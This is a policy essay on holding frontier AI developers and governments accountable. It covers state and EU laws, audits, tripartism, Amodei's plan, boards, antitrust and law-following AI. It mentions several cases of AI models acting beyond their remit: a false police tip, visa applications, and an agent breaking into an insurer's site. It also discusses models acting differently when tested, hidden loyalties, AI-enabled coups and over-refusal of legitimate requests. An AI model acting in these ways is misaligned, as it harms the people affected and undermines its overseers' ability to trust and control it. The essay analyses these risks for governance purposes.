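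The new Congress starts in January 2027, about six weeks before the task force's 120 days run out. Trump can veto its bills, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. But a committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature, and the law firm WilmerHale expects both. A committee could demand the audit reports that go only to company boards under the accord, and compare them with what the companies told the public. If a company refused, the House could vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute. The House could also sue to enforce the subpoena, although such cases can take longer than a Congress's two-year term.

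## Which duties would keep developers answerable?

A legal duty can make a developer provide information every time it trains a model or has an accident, whereas a congressional subpoena gets that information only after something has gone wrong, and only while a committee stays interested. AEI, an American think tank, describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) how California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties for frontier developers. The European Union has its own duties.

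These duties vary in how much power they give outsiders. The weakest let people read what a company writes about itself, and the strongest let an official ban a model.

### The law in December 2026

The laws identify the largest models by the computing power used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
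|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Models** | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties |
| **Companies with the fullest duties** | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any provider of such a model |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
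| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Can officials block a model?** | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime by the model, or a loss of control. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, and must follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. In addition, it must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment, so the state learns something about models that the public never sees.

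New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act closely follows California's law but adds an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

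The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the largest models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission can demand access to a model and restrict or recall it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

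California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, which would hardly matter to Anthropic because it earned that much about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would equal 11 days' revenue.

No federal statute overrides the state laws yet. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties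 for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Under SB 53, anyone can read a developer's framework, and California's attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. But the company writes the framework itself, and a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to reach a set score on a named test. The law therefore gives a careful company a reason to be vague, unless officials insist on detail.

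*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to show their evidence, and gives the state a chance to check it. This is a reasonable first step, but the checking is the weak part. According to the guide, California still needs to become better able to evaluate the evidence and must decide how detailed the frameworks should be. Few people understand these questions, and they move between organizations. Since working on the guide, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

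Disclosure also tends to come late. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a survey of AI rules which found that most apply once a system is in use, after its designers have made the important choices. Regulators of new pesticides, chemicals and dangerous germs start earlier and set conditions on research. Stix and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which a company would send a confidential report to selected agencies before it starts using an advanced model internally. In return, the government could help the company with electricity or security.

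### Incidents and insiders

Officials learn from incident reports about failures that a company would never put in a framework. However, California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It generally covers death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false homicide tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and the model's visa applications would probably not count, although they were useful warnings because nobody had been hurt yet.

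A broader definition that made companies report every odd action by millions of AI agents would send a small office more reports than it could handle. Aviation deals with this problem partly by promising pilots some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes, and by employing analysts to look for patterns. The public would still learn little under SB 53, which keeps individual reports out of public records and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

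A reporting duty also fails if the company does not notice an incident or decides to hide it. Employees may then be the only source of information. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

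Whistleblowers can also lose a lot of money without being dismissed. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An employee whose shares are worth millions may stay quiet even if the law protects their job.

### Who should choose the auditor?

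An outside auditor can look for failures instead of waiting for someone to report them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit. The FRONTIER Act would, as would a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately to members of Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would license auditors, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. The draft would also let developers pay their own auditors, as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

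That condition does not remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report can lose next year's contract. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

Good experimental evidence for this worry comes from another industry. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories then cut their pollution.

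An AI law could copy all of this by having developers pay into a common fund, an agency assign the auditors, and a second team repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. But smokestack emissions have a legal limit and an accepted method of measurement, while experts do not yet agree on how to measure whether a frontier model is safe, so an honest auditor could follow every instruction and still miss a danger.

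Evaluators who work inside the company might notice more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants developers to give these evaluators access much like an employee's, and that Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who reads internal messages and attends meetings could see that a team had skipped a test, which an annual audit would probably miss.

Inspectors who spend years at one company can also become sympathetic to it. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against the bank. The Fed denied it, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. America's nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but normally moves them after at most seven years. To stay independent, AI evaluators would need similar rotation, an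 employer other than the developer, and a right to report concerns without the developer's permission.

### Giving a public-interest group a seat

All these schemes can fail if the official who receives the information does nothing with it. To remedy this, Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed in *Tripartism* (1991) that a public-interest group join the company and the regulator as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in when the regulator negotiates with the company, and be able to sue under the same law if the regulator will not.

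Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to leave some faults unpunished, because companies and regulators often both do better when companies correct problems voluntarily and regulators save penalties for those that cheat. But the long, friendly relationship that makes this cooperation possible also makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator. If a third party can see and challenge their deals, the cooperation can continue and is harder to abuse.

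The simplified model of capture shows part of the mechanism. To silence an official, the company must spend at least s/k, where s is the official's reward for reporting and k the share of the spending that benefits the official. If a group has the same information and a reward g for using it, and k is the same for both, silence is worth buying only if

(s + g) / k < R

Suppose that R, the company's loss from a report, is 100, k is 0.5, s is 30 and g is 25. Silencing only the official costs the company 60, so it gains 40. Silencing both costs 110, which is more than it would lose from the report.

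At a frontier developer, however, R could be several billion dollars, while many campaign groups run on a few million a year. Raising the price of a group's silence will not stop a company that can easily afford it. Ayres and Braithwaite's better answer is to make the group replaceable. If other groups can compete for its place, a company that wins over one may soon face another, and each additional group could expose the arrangement.

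That works only if the groups are independent of one another. Suppose the regulator and the group each have a 30% chance of capture. If the two chances are independent, both fail 9% of the time. If both depend on the same donors and hire from the same companies, the figure could be as high as 30%, and the group would add no protection. A group might also serve a rival of the company it inspects. Public First, which took $20 million from Anthropic, would be a poor choice to inspect OpenAI. An overzealous group might sue over every small fault until companies stopped volunteering information.

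For AI audits, tripartism would mean sending the auditor's full report to the regulator and at least one group outside government and industry. Because some findings are too dangerous to share widely, a few of the group's staff would need security clearance, as some judges' clerks and defence lawyers have. They would have to keep methods of attack secret but would remain free to say that a company had failed to fix a problem. The group would also need computing power and engineers, preferably paid for by a levy that developers could not withhold.

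The right to sue is the hardest part of tripartism to copy in America. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and suspecting a developer of skipping tests doesn't count as one. Congress could follow the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a fraudulent contractor on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. State courts often have looser rules about who can sue, so California or New York could try tripartism first.

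### The power to stop a model

If officials can only fine developers, they can't stop a dangerous release before it happens. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a duty to notify the government could grow into a duty to get its approval. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need approval for it, as they do for rocket launches. They would need a second approval, based on independent tests, before release. Companies that refused to comply could lose access to the newest chips.

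When a model needs approval in advance, the developer has to show that it is safe, and the agency can delay its release by not acting. Anthropic's leaked draft would put the burden of proof on the government instead. The Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh how much blocking the model would harm the developer. Hashim argues that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now, because the draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

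The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic helps explain the draft. Officials had tried to cut the company off from its suppliers, so it had good reason to want a judge to review the next order before it took effect. But judicial review takes time, and evidence that a harm is "imminent" may emerge only after the model has spread.

Merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can ask for more information, which extends the wait, but they must win in court to block the merger. A similar law for AI would give officials time to examine a model without letting them block it on their own. It would work only if the agency had enough experts to use the time.

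### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the outline of a federal law with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each frontier model. The government could block training, internal use or release, through a defined procedure.
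3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei opposes a complete pause and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself and delayed training its next model from November to January. But he argues that voluntary steps cannot be enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

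The plan is much stronger than the bill Anthropic had been circulating six weeks earlier, which would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm the company causes (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Public criticism probably contributed to the change. Safety advocates attacked the draft after it leaked, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had defended the draft as a translation of existing ideas that left out some newer ones, including Amodei's on pacing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand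 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture" because the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would ruin the many small companies that adapt models for business customers.

Fixed costs do favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for Anthropic. For smaller companies, the burden depends on who the law covers. Belfield points out that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and that a threshold based on computing power exempts everyone else. Under SB 53's thresholds, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would be exempt from nearly all the duties. Amodei's outline is also for frontier developers, so Sacks's objection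 applies mainly to a badly drafted version of it.

Thresholds need updating, however. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training that took 10²⁶ FLOP one year takes about 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it used to cover, while a lower one would cover smaller companies. Sacks's objection could become stronger with time.

A better way to judge the charge is to ask which duties would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic:

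| Proposal | Burden on Anthropic | Who might lose more |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessments and incident reports** | Small, since it already publishes some | Developers that disclose less |
| **Licensed testing** | A fixed cost | Developers just above the threshold |
| **Evaluators inside the company** | Small, since it has begun | Developers that have none |
| **Waiting period of 60–90 days** | Large compared with its present 14 days | Depends on what triggers the wait |
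| **Limit on the industry's pace** | Large | Followers, if the limit freezes each company's place |
| **Tighter controls on China** | Little or none | Chinese developers and users of their models |

The effect of the waiting period depends heavily on how its trigger is drafted. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead. If only a model better than every rival's triggers the wait, Anthropic alone has to wait 90 days and loses most of the benefit of its lead. If any model much better than the company's own last one triggers it, every company waits and the order stays the same. A limit on each company's rate of improvement would protect the leader even more, because a follower could never catch up by moving faster.

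The last row is the most convenient for Anthropic. Alongside the five principles, Amodei wants stricter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Cheap Chinese models compete with Anthropic's, and some of their makers may rely on distillation. Amodei also has security reasons for these measures, and he held similar views before Anthropic was so large. But the measures would help Anthropic's sales even if those reasons are wrong.

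Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related point about Amodei's first essay in September, that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. The leaked bill suggests a different kind of self-interest, because in it Anthropic asked for weak auditors, a high bar for blocking a model and protection from state laws, which would have suited its rivals too. If that is capture, it would have benefited the whole industry, and legislators should probably worry more about it than about rules that are too strict for start-ups.

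### Who can overrule the founders?

Company boards might restrain a developer before any regulator hears of a problem. At most companies, directors answer to shareholders, who usually want profit. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some power over their boards to people who are supposed to act in the public interest.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's shares. The company's October 2026 filing to go public adds a second centre of power, the seven co-founders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), their holding company holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. They lose it only if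 the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot overrule the founders even if they all agree. The trust can, by electing directors who would dismiss Amodei or refuse to release a model, but its powers can change. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still holds and the founders' share counts towards the majority, any change to the trust would need the support of both the founders and other shareholders.

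Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The public has no vote in how it does this, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. A town harmed by a careless release could not use this law, though it might sue for damages.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation received about 26% of the shares in the reorganisation of October 2025, roughly as much as Microsoft. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a release. Formally, the foundation can overrule Altman and Brockman, the co-founders who run the company. But most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves.

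In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. All but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but could not make the dismissal last because the company would have been nearly worthless without its staff.

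Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat. They would be more likely to withstand it if they had explained their standards in advance and some of the staff agreed with them. OpenAI also has a check that Anthropic lacks, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose. Both states negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI reorganise, including the safety committee's power over releases. Elected officials may be more useful here than another board inside the company.

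### When restraint becomes a cartel

If no company will slow down alone, the leading developers could agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public statements were an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

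American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. An agreement among rivals to delay better products resembles an agreement to produce less. In a close precedent from 1969, the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising not to do so. Unlike the carmakers, who were accused of delaying a safety improvement, AI developers say they want time to make one.

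That difference may not help them much in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about engineers who had agreed not to compete on price because, they argued, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. It ruled that companies cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because that is for Congress to decide.

The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, even after reading one another's announcements, and they may jointly ask the government for a law. Supporting a slowdown in public is therefore much safer than agreeing on release dates in private. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing models.

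Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation, such as warning a rival about a dangerous capability. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the competition experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Guidance could allow companies to share test methods and warnings while forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. White House approval would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials cannot excuse a price-fixing scheme unless Congress has given them that power.

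If a law set the pace of AI development, companies could follow it without conspiring with each other. But officials would decide how fast each company could move, and the law would need rules to stop them from favouring their friends.

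## How can anyone who commands AI, including a government, be kept within the law?

Rules for officials work only if somebody refuses to help break them. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. He did not carry out the order, many soldiers moved slowly, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it said that citizens' resistance and the troops' passive conduct had made that vote possible.

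Leaders who want to break the law usually need many helpers, any of whom can refuse, stall, resign or tell a reporter. Advanced AI would reduce that need. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and expects AI to let small groups carry out large projects without persuading so many people.

Copies of an AI model are also more alike than people are. Suppose a leader needs 100 people to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. One refusal may not stop the order, but it can expose it. If 100 copies of a single model do the work instead, they will probably all respond the same way, so the leader needs only one model that obeys. This uniformity could also protect the public, because if the model reliably refused, the leader would lose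 all 100 helpers.

People are an imperfect check, but removing them has already done harm. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian welfare scheme called Robodebt used software to estimate people's incomes and demand repayments, which officials had previously done by hand. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people. The scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began, and it continued despite objections from some staff.

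### What would make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses human experts in skills such as strategy, weapons development and cyber operations, and identify three risk factors:

| Risk factor | Who could exploit it | Main safeguards |
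|---|---|---|
| **AI loyal to one leader** | Heads of state, military commanders, company chiefs | Rules against helping with a coup; no one person directs enough military AI to stage one |
| **Hidden loyalties** | Leaders or staff of AI developers, foreign agents | Independent audits of models and their training; strong security inside the developer |
| **Exclusive access to powerful AI** | Developers' leaders, officials in charge of a state project | Sharing capabilities with several institutions; disclosing what models can do and how the developer uses its computing power |

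A military drone that follows every presidential order would surround the parliament if the president told it to. This kind of loyalty may look harmless at first because an army wants its equipment to obey the chain of command. Hidden loyalties are harder to notice, since a model could behave normally until it had a chance to help the person it served. Exclusive access to advanced AI would give a small group better advice and stronger cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop the group would have.

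A coup can succeed without defeating the whole army. In several past cases, according to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene. To prevent a coup, the limit on how much military AI one person can direct would therefore have to be low. However, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies may be cautious about letting AI act alone.

### AI that puts the law above its user

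Another safeguard is to build AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for high-stakes roles, above all in government. It calls a loyal agent without this limit an "AI henchman". A henchman may obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only because getting caught would hurt its employer. Unlike a human henchman, it has no fear of prison and no reason to testify against its employer in return for a lighter sentence.

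Lawsuits are a weak substitute, as their example of a prison shows. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop a medicine, and losing it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, there might be nobody to sue. The federal civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the medical staff believed the note was real, and the state may be immune. Congress or a state could change the law to allow a suit, but damages would not restore the prisoner's sight.

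O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars at the event worried that blaming the AI would distract from its developer. Duties for agents should therefore add to the developer's liability, not replace it.

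Cotra applies the same idea to developers. To prevent the corporate takeover she fears, she would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

Developers already try to do part of this. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid illegal activity. But one of OpenAI's agents still broke into the Australian health insurer's website, and nobody yet knows how to make a model follow such rules reliably.

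### A clearly illegal order and a disputed one

In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' scenarios, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. AI henchmen would carry out the order and make the killing look like a foreign attack. A law-following agent would recognise that killing a civilian politician is murder under military law and violates the laws of war. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the immunity would cover an order to assassinate a rival. Even if the president could not be prosecuted, the order would still be unlawful, and both a soldier and the agent would have a duty to disobey it. Ideally the agent would also report the order to someone the president cannot dismiss.

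Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to buy phone location data from data brokers and map the movements of everyone in a city. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain extended location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it could buy commercially, but civil liberties lawyers read the ruling more broadly.

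If the agent refuses, it may block lawful intelligence work, but if it complies, it may violate the privacy of a million people who will never find out. A sensible agent would pause and ask for a written legal opinion from a named official. Meanwhile, it could do any part of the task that was clearly lawful, such as tracing one suspect under a warrant. It would also keep a record for the courts and the legislature.

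Sending doubtful orders to a person would also reduce the harm from the agent's mistakes. Suppose one order in 1,000 is illegal, and the agent refuses 99% of illegal orders and 1% of legal ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse 99 illegal ones and 999 legal ones. About ten of every eleven refusals would be wrong, so quick human review would be essential.

In combat there may be no time for review. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage, and the workshop report cites the view that no abstract calculation can settle whether the harm is excessive. An AI weapon could leave allied soldiers to die by wrongly refusing to attack, or kill civilians by being too permissive. Such decisions should therefore stay with a commander who knows the circumstances.

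### Who decides what the law means?

AI has quickly become better at reading law. In 2022 GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades. But skill at legal argument does not give a model the authority to settle what the law is. A model that relied entirely on its own judgement might reach a conclusion no court would accept and act on it in thousands of offices at once.

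O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide. This ties the agent to a human authority, but many rules that bind presidents never reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore some ways of escaping punishment, such as a pardon or hidden evidence. Otherwise it might correctly predict that nobody would be punished for an illegal act.

Government lawyers could decide instead. In the United States the president can issue, usually through the Justice Department, legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. But if AI agents had to accept every such opinion, a president would need only one cooperative lawyer to have unlawful orders carried out. In 2002 the department's lawyers approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, relying on a definition of torture so narrow that the department withdrew the main memo two years later.

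The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude differed from a request for law-following AI, because the Pentagon would have decided what was lawful. A law-following AI could disagree with the Pentagon's interpretation. A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to follow published government opinions on doubtful legal questions until a court ruled, but give secret opinions no weight.

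Courts would then become much more powerful, because one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges from around the country should hear such cases first. This would reduce the influence of an eccentric judge and make it harder to put pressure on the court.

### When the law itself is oppressive

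The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let officials order Americans to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Many refused, and some hid the fugitives. An AI that obeyed every law would have helped the slave catchers. Today, China's National Intelligence Law might require such an AI to help that country's intelligence services.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to AI obeying the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law. They do not want it to obey every law, and they accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. They also see the law as one limit among several, so a model could decline a lawful but cruel task. But someone would have to choose the other limits, and the obvious candidate is the developer.

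One way to limit the harm is to be stricter with AI that works for the state than with AI that works for citizens. Current models seem to do the opposite. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that they refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A tenant facing an absurd rule should get more benefit of the doubt than a police force with an unlawful plan, because the tenant poses far less danger.

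Law-following AI is therefore most useful where courts and elections still work, since a ruler who writes the laws could use it to oppress people more efficiently.

### How could an outsider check?

O'Keefe and colleagues would make agencies test an AI agent before using it in a sensitive role, and require a minimum score. Testers could give it thousands of lawful and unlawful orders, some apparently from the president, and count the unlawful orders it obeys and the lawful ones it refuses. Even if a model refused all of 3,000 illegal orders, testers could be 95% confident only that it would obey fewer than about one in 1,000 similar orders.

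Real orders may also differ from those in the test, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, a risk Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Testers could also miss a hidden loyalty if they never create the situation that would reveal it.

Outsiders therefore need to examine how the developer made the model as well as how it behaves. They could inspect training records and find out who could change the model. They could also confirm that an agency was using the model they had tested by checking a digital fingerprint of its weights, which changes if anyone alters even one number. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends repeating legal tests periodically and publishing both the rules for a model's behaviour and its system prompts, the standing instructions it receives before a user's request. Military prompts may have to stay secret,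 but inspectors with security clearance could read them and report to the legislature. As with company audits, the organisation under inspection should not choose the inspectors.

### Limits on government use

Even a model that passed every test would need institutions around it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt as the technology changes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide authority over AI among several bodies, drawing on federalism and the separation of powers. The effect of these broad principles depends on the details.

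Legislatures, courts and auditors need advanced AI of their own. Suppose a court can examine 100 of the 1,000 decisions an agency makes each year. If AI lets the agency make 10,000 decisions and the court gets no extra help, the share it can examine falls from 10% to 1%. Legislators and judges should have their own contracts and computers, because otherwise the executive could read their questions or cut off their access. They should also use a different supplier from the agencies they oversee, so that one compromised model could not mislead both.

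Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of selling a model with a hidden loyalty. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14%. Using several suppliers is safer only if no single supplier's systems could carry out a coup alone and the others could stop them. The risks would be less independent if the suppliers trained their models on one another's outputs.

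Every important instruction to a government AI should leave a record that the person who gave it cannot erase. An inspector inside the executive may not be independent enough to keep these records. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Copies of the records should therefore go to a body that answers to the legislature or the courts.

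Emergency powers need expiry dates that the executive cannot extend alone. American presidents must renew a national emergency every year, but they can do so without a vote in Congress. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. If a crisis seemed to justify mass surveillance with AI, permission could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it, with the system losing access to the data the same day. South Korea's constitution let lawmakers end Yoon's martial law by a simple majority.

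A named person should also be responsible for each serious decision, such as an arrest or an air strike. A signature alone is not enough, because an officer who has to approve 200 targets in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* argues that soldiers who rubber-stamp an AI's list of targets violate international law. Limiting how many decisions one person may approve would allow more time to review each one. If the law also treated an AI's acts as those of the official who deployed it, the prisoner who lost his medicine would have someone to sue.

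80,000 Hours warns that powerful people may remove safeguards when they become inconvenient. A leader would find it harder to abolish any of these limits if they were in statutes or the constitution, and if removing one required the agreement of a body the leader did not control.

### Does a model that refuses give power to its maker?

Hegseth's complaint about a company's veto also applies to any model that can refuse a government's orders, because that ability may shift power from elected leaders to the company that trained the model. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* expresses alarm that corporate safety teams make important choices about warfare "without democratic mandate, judicial review, or treaty obligation".

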